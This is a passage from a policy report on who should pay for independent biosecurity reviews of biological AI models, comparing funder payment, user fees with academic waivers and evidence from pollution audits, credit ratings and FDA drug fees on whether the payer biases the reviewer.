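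A review of one model would normally be a direct cost because it serves one project. If the lab bought the review as a service, overheads would usually apply to the whole price. At an overhead rate of 58%, a $60,000 review would add $34,800 in overheads, and the funder would pay $94,800. If the lab instead made the reviewer a research partner with a share of the grant, NIH would allow overheads on only the first $25,000, according to UCSF's *NIH Implementation of Uniform Administrative Requirements for Federal Financial Assistance*, and the funder would pay $74,500. A funder could avoid these overheads by paying the reviewer directly.

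Universities could also pay for reviews out of overheads, but that money is politically vulnerable. In January 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling blocking a 15% cap on NIH overhead rates, and the administration did not appeal again, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). Congress has also barred NIH from changing how it sets the rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* describes similar restrictions on other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. But the current stopgap funding law that continues the bar expires on 11 December 2026, and the White House's 2027 budget would remove the bar at NIH and bring back the cap.

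A 15% cap on overheads would cut them to $9,000 on a $60,000 review, so a review written into a grant would cost the funder less. But most universities would lose 15% to 20% of their annual NIH funding, leaving them less able to pay for reviews that no grant covered. Many private foundations already pay overheads of 15% or less.

A lab might also have trouble using grant money for a review that the grant did not mention. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed that federal grants should pay publication costs only if the grant requires them and the agency approves them in advance, according to NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*. Congress has blocked the new rules for now. A similar rule for review fees would penalise a lab that sought a review voluntarily. It would be safest for the grant to require the review and state how much the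 lab may spend on it.

### Two NIH precedents

NIH already pays for some of the work it requires. Since January 2023 it has required most of the researchers it funds to plan how they will manage and share their data. Applicants can ask for money to prepare the data and pay an outside archive, but not for equipment or services that overheads already cover. Grant recipients must pay the archive before the grant ends, even if it will keep the data for another ten years. According to Harvard Medical School, they have also had to describe their progress on data sharing in regular reports to NIH since October 2026.

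A funder could treat model review in much the same way, as a service that the lab buys from outside and reports on. The main difference is that nearly every lab will have data to share, while only a few will build a model that needs a full review, so a fixed sum for review in every grant would mostly go unused.

The other precedent is NIH's requirement, in force since 2018, that most US studies following the same plan at several sites use a single ethics board instead of one at each site. Applicants who justify the extra cost of this shared review can request it as a direct cost, but they can't also recover it through overheads. NIH published worked examples to show universities which costs to charge directly and which to cover through overheads. A funder that required model reviews would need to publish similar guidance, because a university's own staff might help prepare the documents while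 an outside reviewer did the tests.

Ethics review closely resembles model review in one respect, since a board judges whether a project puts other people at risk. But ethics review mostly happens before a study begins, when the grant still has money in it. A reviewer can't fully test a model until the lab has built it, and by then the grant may be spent.

### What happens if the funder doesn't pay

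Suppose a lab receives $400,000 for direct costs to build a genome model, and triage then flags the model for a computer-based review. For simplicity, assume that a 58% overhead rate applies to all the lab's direct costs.

| Arrangement | Funder's total cost | Direct costs left for research |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $632,000 | $400,000 |
| Funder requires review but adds no money | $632,000 | $340,000 |
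| Funder adds the fee to the grant | $726,800 | $400,000 |
| Funder pays the reviewer itself | $692,000 | $400,000 |

If the funder requires review but adds no money for it, the lab loses 15% of its research budget. The lab also learns about the bill late, when it has probably committed most of the grant to salaries. It might respond by dropping an experiment, delaying the release or describing its model in a way that avoids a flag. These are the same problems that a developer-pays scheme has, because the developer is still paying and the funder is only enforcing the requirement.

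Paying the reviewer directly saves the funder $34,800 per review compared with putting the fee in the grant. The saving is much larger if the funder would otherwise add the fee to every grant in advance. Doing that for 100 models would cost $9.48 million. If triage flagged five of them, paying directly for those five reviews would cost $300,000. The funder should therefore hold the money centrally and spend it only on the models that triage flags.

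### What funders have promised and what others ask of them

Some funders have already signed NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), a voluntary pledge to review proposals for safety and security risks before funding them and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. They also promise to put someone in charge of this work and share what they learn. According to NTI, the founding signatories were Sentinel Bio, the Global Health Security Fund and CEPI, which funds vaccine development.

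The Compact deals with computational research more directly than the US policy does. Its suggested reviews cover such work if it has "potentially harmful applications when transitioning from digital designs to physical biological systems". However, the reviews are meant for projects that involve, or might generate, highly transmissible and virulent agents, so a general protein-design model might not qualify. The Compact also suggests that funders set aside a fraction of grant funds for safety and security, and suspend or end funding after a major violation. These are examples that signatories don't have to adopt. The Compact doesn't require an outside review of a finished model.

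Funders met in October 2024 and again in May 2025, when representatives of non-governmental funders discussed how to build safety into funding decisions, according to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*. CEPI has since published its first biosecurity policy, and its *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* describes funders as responsible for "defining baseline expectations". HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders* reports that NTI has also published advice on assessing projects that involve infectious agents, toxins and other hazardous materials. Funders would probably need separate advice for AI models.

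A review is of limited use if the lab can't afford to follow its recommendations. In January 2026 Carter and Butchello advised funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who control access to their models properly. Under their proposal, anyone could download models in the lowest of four risk categories. For the others, users would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter checks for riskier models. Besides the hosting and staff costs that Rivera describes, the developers and funders they interviewed mentioned legal fees. Carter and Butchello also want funders to pay for new hosting platforms and for risk-assessment guides checked by biosecurity experts. These guides could make triage more consistent.

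Scientists might not trust the platform's host. Some people told Carter and Butchello that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. One said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests led to funding cuts or intimidation. An independent platform with several funders could reduce these worries.

NTI has also asked Congress to reserve at least 1% to 2% of federal biotechnology investment for innovation in biosafety and biosecurity. A national commission had proposed investing at least $15 billion in biotechnology over five years, and 1% to 2% of that would be $30 million to $60 million a year. The $6 million review programme would take 10% to 20% of this annual amount. But NTI wants the money spent on new technical solutions, which might include test sets for biological models but would not obviously include fees for routine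 reviews. It separately asks for mandatory biosecurity reviews before agencies fund risky research, and for at least $8 million a year for CAISI to develop safety standards for AI in biology.

Philanthropists already pay for some outside evaluation. Sentinel Bio supported Epoch AI's survey of biological models and Carter and Butchello's work. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists launched in 2023 with more than $10 million, gives grants for independent research on the risks of advanced AI, including biological risks. Donations also pay for SecureBio's free assessments. Most of this money has gone to research or to testing general-purpose AI, and no public grant seems to have paid for a full review of a named university model. A foundation could start with a small trial of ten computer-based reviews, which would cost $600,000 if the tests already existed.

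### Models with no grant or several funders

Grant conditions apply only to models supported by grants. Federal agencies paid for 39.6% of US basic research in 2022 and nonprofit organisations for 8.4%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because grant conditions would miss models funded in other ways, there is good reason to accept Bloomfield and colleagues' view that the duty to have a model reviewed should not depend on who funded the work.

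The July 2026 policy partly closes the gap for dangerous experiments by putting duties on whole institutions. A university that takes federal life sciences money must also look for risky privately funded projects and report them every year to its main federal funder. If the same rule applied to AI models, it would cover a donor-funded model at almost any major US research university, but not one at a company or institute that took no federal money. Only new legislation could stop dangerous experiments at every US organisation, according to a footnote in the policy, and the same is true of unreviewed models.

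The rule would also not determine who pays to review the donor-funded model. The federal agency would have no grant to cover the fee, so the donor or the university would have to pay it unless the agency opened its central fund to all models at the universities it supports.

Some developers, such as the Institute for Protein Design, have several funders. Without a rule, each funder might wait for the others to pay, or they might all demand separate reviews. The largest funder could arrange one review and split the bill among them in proportion to their funding. For a $60,000 review, funders providing 50%, 30% and 20% of a project's money would pay $30,000, $18,000 and $12,000.

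Universities already negotiate their overhead rates with one federal agency, and the others generally accept the result. Federal agencies could do the same with reviews. They couldn't force a private foundation to pay its share, but signatories to the Bio Funders Compact could agree to accept each other's reviews and divide the cost.

### Reviews after the grant has ended

Funders could pay in advance for reviews that take place after a grant has ended, following the model of the data-sharing rules. Prepayment suits data archiving because the lab knows it will need an archive, but most prepaid reviews would go unused.

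A central fund would work better, since its money would still be available after the grant ended. It could cover any model released within, say, three years of the grant's end, including new versions that needed another review. The lab would still need someone to answer the reviewer's questions, so the university should name a permanent staff member to do this if the student who built the model leaves.

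Grants can also end early. The budget office's proposed rules would let an agency terminate a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). If the review money were part of the grant, the lab could lose it just as it was deciding whether to release an unfinished model. A separate fund would avoid this, provided the agency couldn't cancel the review along with the grant.

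After a grant ends, a funder can still refuse applications from a lab that releases a flagged model without review. This threat works well on a professor who needs another grant, but much less well on a researcher who has moved to a company or another country.

### Small funders

If a small foundation gave a lab $200,000 and then had to buy a $60,000 review, its costs would rise by 30%. It might decide that biological AI was too expensive and fund some other kind of biology instead. Nobody seems to have measured how many foundations would do this, but small grants often pay for early work that larger funders consider too speculative.

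Sharing the cost across all models would make leaving less likely, because about $4,900 per model is 2.5% of a $200,000 grant. Small foundations could pay that amount into a large funder's review programme for each new model they supported, and owe nothing more if triage flagged the model. The large funder could also waive the payment, since it would need the same reviewers and tests for its own grants anyway. Models should still go through triage when the payment is waived, because a small grant can pay for a dangerous model.

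## The case for user fees with waivers for academic developers

Research funders can pay only for models connected to their grants, and small foundations might struggle to do even that. A user fee would instead raise the money from companies, which would pay a charge, set by rule, into a common fund. The fund would cover everyone's reviews, and university labs would pay nothing. Drug and nuclear regulators in the United States already finance much of their work through fees, but they have many wealthy companies to charge. A fund for biological models might have about ten payers a year, each owing roughly six times the cost of its own review.

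### A fee on developers or a levy on users

Under a user-fee system, a company that wants to release a model pays a fund, and the fund pays the reviewer. The company can't look for a lenient reviewer or threaten to withhold payment, because it owes the same amount whatever the reviewer finds. Critics of drug regulation argue, however, that a reviewer can still come to depend on the industry as a whole. A law can set fees for several years at a time, which partly protects the programme from annual budget disputes. The cost also falls on companies that expect to profit from their models.

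A levy would charge the people who use models or buy related services. Its main advantage over a fee on developers is that it can reach companies that profit from academic work, such as a drug company that uses a university's free model.

A levy would be hard to collect from users directly, because nobody has a full record of who runs a downloaded model. Suppliers of synthetic DNA would be easier to charge. Most designs have to be made into DNA before anyone can test them, and suppliers already send invoices, so they could add a small percentage to each bill. But many customers order DNA that no AI model designed, and they would pay too. University labs also buy DNA, so the levy would take back some of what the waiver had saved them. A high levy could also make biosecurity worse by sending customers to cheaper suppliers that don't screen orders.

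### How US drug fees work

Congress introduced drug fees in 1992, when companies often waited two years or more for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new medicine. The FDA charges one fee for certain applications and another for certain approved products, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*. An application with clinical data now costs $4,600,753, down from $4,682,003 the year before (RAPS, *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*).

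By law, application fees provide 20% of the revenue and annual product fees provide 80%. This makes the income steadier, because the number of drugs on sale changes less from year to year than the number of new applications. Product fees also arrive early. The fees for the 2027 fiscal year were due by its first day, 1 October 2026, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

The FDA sets its fees to raise the revenue it needs, starting from a base of about $1.5 billion for 2027. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027 Gulp* (2026) notes that the application fee depends on the average number of fee-paying applications over ten years. Waived applications don't count towards that average, so the companies that pay cover the cost of those that don't. An increase in the number of payers lowers the fee for each. Fees for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological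 medicines, held steady or fell for 2027, probably because the FDA expected many more applications, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces Biosimilar User Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026).

The FDA waives the whole application fee for a company's first drug if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market. The same rule would suit a start-up that builds protein models, but not a university lab, because most research universities employ thousands of people. Two other forms of relief would fit academic models better. The FDA can reduce a fee when an applicant's resources are so limited that the fee would obstruct innovation, and it usually charges no application fee for a drug that treats a rare disease.

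Taxpayers still help fund the FDA's regulation of human drugs, though industry fees cover about two-thirds of the spending. The agency can collect drug fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set minimum, so Congress can't simply replace tax money with fees. Congress also has to renew the fee law every five years, and the FDA says the current term ends in September 2027.

### Fee relief for academics in Europe

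The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, reduces fees for academic developers mainly on early advice. Companies normally pay tens of thousands of euros for the agency's opinion on how to test a drug. Academic developers get this advice free if the drug is for a rare disease, or if the EMA has accepted it into PRIME, a scheme for promising medicines that meet an unmet need. In a pilot, the EMA has also offered extra help and fee relief to a few academic and nonprofit developers of gene and cell therapies.

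Free expert advice before labs train their models can prevent expensive mistakes. A review fund could give 30 labs two days of advice each for $75,000 a year, slightly more than the price of one computer-based review.

To get free advice on a rare-disease drug, an academic group must be based in the European Economic Area. It can't be owned or funded by a drug company, or have an agreement with one to sponsor the project. These conditions stop companies from using a university to avoid the fee. A fund for biological models would need a similar rule, but a strict version might exclude the Institute for Protein Design, which has support from Microsoft. It might be enough to deny the waiver when a company has exclusive rights to the model.

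### How universities lost and regained a nuclear exemption

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both power stations and university research reactors. In 1990 Congress told it to recover about 100% of its budget from the organisations it regulates and to divide the cost fairly among them. The NRC charged for specific services, such as inspections, and raised the rest through annual fees. It exempted nonprofit educational institutions from the annual fees, partly because it believed they couldn't pass the cost on to customers. Operators of power reactors paid more to make up the difference.

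Two companies, Allied-Signal and Combustion Engineering, challenged the fees in court. Allied-Signal converted uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a step in making nuclear fuel, and argued that it couldn't pass on the cost either. It said a sale could depend on a price difference of one cent a pound, and its foreign competitors paid no such fees.

Lesar (1993), *Review of Proposed Rule Entitled Revision of Fee Schedules; 100% Fee Recovery*, an NRC draft, describes a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington on 16 March 1993. The court accepted that the NRC didn't have to study the finances of about 6,800 licence holders. But it found that the NRC had accepted an argument for exempting universities and rejected the same argument for Allied-Signal without explaining the difference. The judges told the NRC to produce a reasoned policy. They also suggested a better justification for the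 exemption, which was that education might bring society exceptionally large benefits that tuition fees don't capture.

The ruling did not oblige the NRC to charge universities. The NRC at first proposed to keep the exemption and asked for comments on the court's suggestion. According to the NRC's final rule (Scroggins 1993), universities replied that their work benefited society and that they would struggle to pay, but nobody addressed the size of the benefits in detail. A hospital, a nonprofit institute, a utility and a fuel company all opposed the exemption. The NRC withdrew it in July 1993, saying that the evidence it had could not justify special treatment. Universities then owed $62,100 a year for each research reactor (NRC 1994).

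Ten days after the new rule appeared, Cornell University and 11 other universities and colleges asked the NRC to reconsider it, according to an NRC press release. The NRC sent staff to several campuses to see how they used nuclear materials, and in September it proposed restoring the exemption. The proposal drew more than 200 comments, mostly in favour. Many universities said the fee would use up a research reactor's entire operating budget.

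The NRC also hired an economist, who provided the reasoning that the universities had not. Walters (1994), in *Restoration of the Generic Exemption from Annual Fees for Nonprofit Educational Institutions*, found the argument about education's wider benefits plausible but weak, because nobody had measured those benefits and universities already received large subsidies. At Cornell, for example, students paid only 29% of the cost of their education.

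Walters made a stronger argument by treating new knowledge as a public good. Scientists at Wayne State University were using a nuclear technique to find out which of four methods of resuscitating patients after shock worked best. Charging hospitals for the answer would be wasteful, and it would fail in practice because the first hospital to buy it could pass it on. Without a subsidy, it might be that nobody would do such research.

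From this, Walters derived a test. The NRC should exempt an educational institution if it used a meaningful share of its nuclear facilities or materials for research whose findings it shared widely and without charge. Nuclear medicine physicians would fail this test because they sold treatment to individual patients. They had also asked for an exemption, and the NRC turned them down. According to an NRC paper from February 1994, its staff had advised that new exemption criteria were unnecessary because the existing fee rules already set out when a medical licence holder could get an exemption.

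In March 1994 the NRC restored the fee exemption for universities. The official record that Lessler (1994) assembled in *Documents Comprising Regulatory History for Final Rule* shows that the NRC adopted the public-good argument. The NRC refunded the universities' 1993 fees and didn't bill anyone else for the shortfall. In later years, power reactor operators would cover the cost unless Congress changed the law, though many commenters wanted taxpayers to cover it.

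### What the nuclear exemption covers today

The exemption is still in force. It doesn't cover licences for treating people, selling services, distributing nuclear material or working under a government contract, according to eCFR's *Annual Fees for Reactor Licenses and Fuel Cycle Licenses and Materials Licenses* (2026). A fund for biological models could copy these limits by waiving the fee when a university publishes a model for research and charging it when the university sells access to the model.

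Walters's test also suits the field because it depends on whether a lab shares its findings. A lab that published a paper but kept a dangerous model's weights private would still qualify, but might not under an exact copy of the Department of Energy's rule.

The definition of an educational institution is less suitable. The institution must have education as its main function and award academic degrees, so Arc and Biohub would have to pay, while the Institute for Protein Design, which belongs to a university, would be exempt despite its wealthy donors. A small research institute with no students would also have to pay. Walters suggested that such institutes might qualify, but the NRC said it had too little information to exempt them as a group and invited them to apply individually. The $6 million budget limit suggested earlier would deal with all these cases better.

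Taxpayers now cover the cost of the exemption, as many commenters wanted in 1994. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $13.7 million and excludes it from the amount that licence holders must repay. The 95 operating power reactors could easily cover it instead. Each would owe about $144,000 more, or 2.6% of its current $5.554 million annual fee.

Unlike power stations, most research reactors and other non-power facilities are exempt from fees, which leaves few to share their group's costs. In 2026 the NRC increased tax-funded relief for this group from $1.3 million to $7.5 million, to keep fees fair and stable for the facilities that still pay. Each of them still owes $98,200. A fund for biological models would probably resemble this small group more than the power stations.

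### What each company would pay

Suppose companies had to cover the whole $6 million cost of a selective programme. About $2.1 million of this is shared cost, made up of $0.5 million for triage and $1.6 million for building tests. The remaining $3.9 million pays for 40 full reviews, including ten with laboratory tests, at an average of $97,500 each. If n companies pay for one review each and the fund waives the fee for a academic reviews, each company owes:

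fee = $97,500 + ($2,100,000 + $97,500 × a) ÷ n

The first amount covers the company's own review. The rest is its share of the common costs and of the free academic reviews.

| Paying companies (n) | Waived academic reviews (a) | Fee per company | Part of the fee that pays for academic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | $150,000 | $0 |
| 30 | 10 | $200,000 | $32,500 |
| 20 | 20 | $300,000 | $97,500 |
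| 10 | 30 | $600,000 | $292,500 |
| 4 | 36 | $1,500,000 | $877,500 |

If universities build 30 of the 40 flagged models, as assumed earlier, each company owes $600,000, and almost half of that pays for academic reviews. The $600,000 fee is 13% of the FDA's application fee, but a successful drug can bring in years of exclusive sales, while a model may never earn anything. The company in the earlier example would not release its drug-design model at this fee, because it valued the model at $500,000.

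High fees could also drive away the companies that fund the reviews. If two of the ten companies abandoned their models, the fund would save $195,000 on reviews, but the other eight would owe about $726,000 each. If two more dropped out, the fee would reach $935,000. Companies might also complain, as some commenters did about the nuclear exemption, that waivers give universities an unfair advantage.

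With so few payers, the fund's income would be unpredictable. If the fund set the fee at $600,000 and expected ten companies to pay, but only six did, it would collect $3.6 million against costs of about $5.6 million. The FDA can base its fee on ten years of applications, but a new fund would have no such history, so it would need a reserve or a government guarantee, at least at first.

The cost of a review also depends on the reviewer's overheads. The estimate for a computer-based review assumes 40 expert days at $1,250 each, or about $156 an hour for an eight-hour day. The NRC charges $337 an hour, which includes managers, offices and other support. At that rate, the 40 days would cost about $108,000 instead of $50,000. Developers of advanced reactors pay only $154 an hour because Congress has excluded most overheads from their bills. A fund could offer the same discount to universities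 that can afford part of the cost.

### Filling the gap

The fund could limit each company's fee to $150,000, the amount it would owe if nobody had a waiver. Ten companies would then contribute $1.5 million a year, and the fund would need another $4.5 million from other sources.

An annual charge on commercial products, similar to the FDA's product fee, could provide part of this funding. If 100 companies that sell access to biological models, or software built on them, each paid $20,000, the charge would raise $2 million a year. The number of companies is hypothetical, since nobody seems to have counted them. The charge would spread the cost much more widely than a fee on new models, and it would also apply to companies that sell services based on a university's free model.

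A 0.25% levy on synthetic DNA could raise the last $2.5 million if suppliers sold $1 billion of DNA a year to customers covered by the levy. A university lab that spent $50,000 a year on DNA would pay $125. The sales figure is again only an illustration, but the levy could be small enough to have little effect on where people buy DNA.

General taxation would be simpler, because $2.5 million hardly justifies a new system for collecting money from DNA suppliers. The levy makes more sense if Congress won't provide the money, or if it also pays for something larger, such as the screening standards that NIST has to develop.

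The US government would probably need a new law for any of these charges. A 1952 law, which the NRC uses for its hourly charges, already lets agencies bill identifiable recipients for services. But a fee that also pays for other people's reviews goes beyond billing recipients for their own, and both the FDA and the NRC have separate laws authorising their wider fees.

### Public money where no company will pay

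US agriculture has a similar problem with crops grown on too small a scale to attract pesticide companies. Before farmers can use a pesticide on a food crop, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually has to set a legal limit for the residue left on the food, which requires data from field trials. Companies pay for trials on maize and soybeans, where they can expect large sales, but have little reason to pay for them on many fruits, vegetables and herbs.

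The IR-4 Project fills this gap with public money. The directors of state agricultural research stations set it up in 1963, and in recent years the federal government has given it roughly $15 million a year. Growers and researchers propose crops and pests, and attendees at a national meeting choose the priorities. Scientists run field trials, laboratories measure the residues, and IR-4 sends the results to the EPA. The law also lets the EPA waive its review fee for these requests when a waiver is in the public interest.

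A similar project could build and maintain tests for the kinds of biological model that come mainly from universities. Companies would then pay for reviews of their own models, while public money would cover tests needed by too few companies to be funded through fees. Each set of tests would cost $600,000, so $1.2 million a year would pay for two. If the fund no longer had to cover any of the $1.6 million cost of tests, the fee for each of ten paying companies would fall from $600,000 to $440,000.

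Growers want the pesticides and lobby for IR-4's work, an advantage that a model-testing project would lack. The manufacturer also has to support the new use, so before trials begin it has usually decided that it is willing to sell the product for that crop. University labs might not campaign for tests that could delay their own models, so the project would need support from public-health or biosecurity agencies to keep its budget.

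## Whether the payer influences what the reviewer finds

A lab that hires its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, which a company paying into a common fund can't do. Critics of developer-pays expect such reviewers to go easy on their customers, because a reviewer who reports problems may lose the next contract. Defenders answer that a reviewer known to be lenient would soon lose the reputation that customers pay for, and that an accrediting body can expel reviewers who cheat. Nobody appears to have tested either claim on biological AI models. The best evidence comes from an experiment with factory audits in India, with weaker evidence from studies of credit ratings and drug approvals.

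### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system already had the kind of safeguards that people who want developers to pay for review rely on. The regulator accredited auditors and recertified them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its accreditation.

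Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid less for audit reports than an honest audit would cost. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480). Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

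The researchers and the regulator then tried a new system in the regions around the state's two largest cities. Of the 473 plants there that needed this kind of audit, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. They set a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

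The colleges also checked a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported many of these plants as just within the legal limits when they were well over them. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of these plants over the limit, while the colleges measured 59% over it.

| Result | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants with assigned auditors paid from the pool |
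|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some misreporting continued. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better auditors.

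About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most harshly. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The gap between the two groups depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

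Industrial plants seem to have cut pollution only where they expected a heavy penalty. An honest review of an AI model may likewise achieve little unless it can have legal or funding consequences.

### What made the auditors more honest

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and repeat checks as one package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from central payment.

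Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, however, so something else could have caused the jump. The evidence on repeat checks is more tentative. Auditors hired by the plants they audited reported more accurately when the colleges had recently checked one of their clients. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, because firms that worked under both systems had the money whichever plant they were auditing.

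Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. An assigned auditor who faced no checks could take the fee and skip the work. A plant that chose its own auditor would still prefer a lenient one, even if a pool paid. A review scheme that copied only the pool might therefore get little of the benefit. For the whole package, they tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution.

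### How far reputation protects a reviewer

Reputation kept a few Gujarat auditors honest. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen firms reported less pollution, on average, than the colleges found, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. The other two showed no significant bias. More accurate firms appeared to earn more. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance.

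Clients of the accurate firms also faced fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired strict auditors to show the regulator they would comply, while dirtier plants mostly settled for poor audits. *The Market for Liars*, a theoretical paper, describes a similar split. Reputable auditors refuse bribes and charge more, while others take bribes because refusing would not earn them a good reputation. If reviewers of biological models divided this way, labs with harmless models would hire strict reviewers and a lab with a dangerous model would look for a lenient one.

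The defenders have better evidence from financial auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, and *Reputation Effects In The Market Of Certifiers* finds that auditors with signs of poor quality then lost business. But listed companies, unlike university labs, have investors who care whether an audit is credible. For lab reviews, journals or funders would have to take the investors' place by rejecting reports from reviewers they distrust.

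A certifier's concern for its reputation can also lead it to provide less accurate information, according to a theoretical model by Bouvard and Levy (2018). In the model, competition between certifiers eases the problem if each seller can use only one certifier, and worsens it if sellers can collect several certificates. That is an argument for allowing only one official review of each AI model.

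### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors once paid for the ratings, but the largest agencies now charge the companies and governments that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds that gave it a greater conflict of interest, because it expected larger fees or the borrower was less likely to repay.

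A higher rating may be accurate, so *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* compares S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that S&P had rated more generously than Egan-Jones did were riskier. The paper concludes that honest disagreement explains only part of the difference in ratings and that inflation explains some of the rest.

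The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer payment produces a less biased signal than the alternatives. It finds that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is good evidence that the agencies put bonds in roughly the right order, but the order would be the same if every rating were one grade too high. A reviewer of AI models could also rank them correctly and still pass too many.

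Changing the payer may only change who benefits from the bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some of the investors who paid it would have welcomed this, because a good rating let them hold those bonds while setting aside less capital. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings, but argues that ending issuer payment would not by itself make ratings more accurate.

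### Drug fees and deadlines

A drug company can't take its application to another US regulator, so any leniency at the FDA would have to come from the agency's dependence on the whole industry or from conditions attached to the fees. According to the Harvard Gazette (2008), the 1992 fee law required the FDA to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts. Congress shortened the deadline to 10 months in 1997.

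Among drugs approved after the 1992 law, 26.7% later left the market or received the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 21.2% of drugs approved earlier. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, also found that safety withdrawals had recently risen and that the FDA's reviewers had heavier workloads and less training. However, Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Withdrawal Rate In Post-User Fee Era Higher Than Pre-PDUFA* describes only a slight rise in withdrawals and mentions a Tufts University study that found no link between review speed and later withdrawal.

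These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the fees, because deadlines and extra staff arrived with them. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, looked at the deadlines more directly, using approvals since 1950. He found that the timing of approvals changed abruptly after 1992, and a disproportionate number came just before the deadline. Drugs approved at that point were more likely to have safety problems later, as FDAnews' *PDUFA Deadlines May Undermine Drug Safety, Expert Says* reports.

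Carpenter's work is stronger evidence against tight deadlines than against industry money, since a tax-funded agency with the same deadline might rush too. The 60-day limit on model reviews suggested earlier would carry this risk. Reviewers should be able to extend the limit when they have doubts about a model, without losing funding.

### Conflicts when someone else pays

A government may want its own scientists and companies to succeed. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress voted in 1974 to split it up, largely because of that conflict, and made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the regulator. A science ministry that funds protein design and also reviews the results would have a similar conflict. Officials could also be too strict, because the public would blame them for an outbreak but might never hear about a useful model they had delayed.

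A research funder that reviews its own grantee is partly judging its own decision. If the reviewer finds the model too dangerous to release, the funder has little to show for its grant and may face questions about why it funded the work. Its staff might welcome a mild report. The July 2026 US policy on dangerous experiments, which replaced the 2024 rules, should reduce this problem by having federal agencies set up a single independent body to make recommendations on risky proposals. Funders could do the same for AI models.

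Philanthropists may prefer alarming findings. A donor who gives to reduce biological risk has less reason to continue if reviews keep finding the models harmless, and an evaluator that depends on that donor knows this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that financial auditing rules commonly treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. It would make sense to apply the same test to donors, though many young nonprofits would fail it.

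Nobody seems to have measured any of these three biases in AI evaluation. Researchers have studied them less than the bias from developer payment, but that isn't evidence that they are smaller.

### Which AI evaluators take developers' money

Some evaluators refuse payment from AI companies. METR relies mainly on donations and turns down money from frontier AI companies and their employees, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. Independence is expensive because METR must compete with AI companies for staff, as Barnes points out in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

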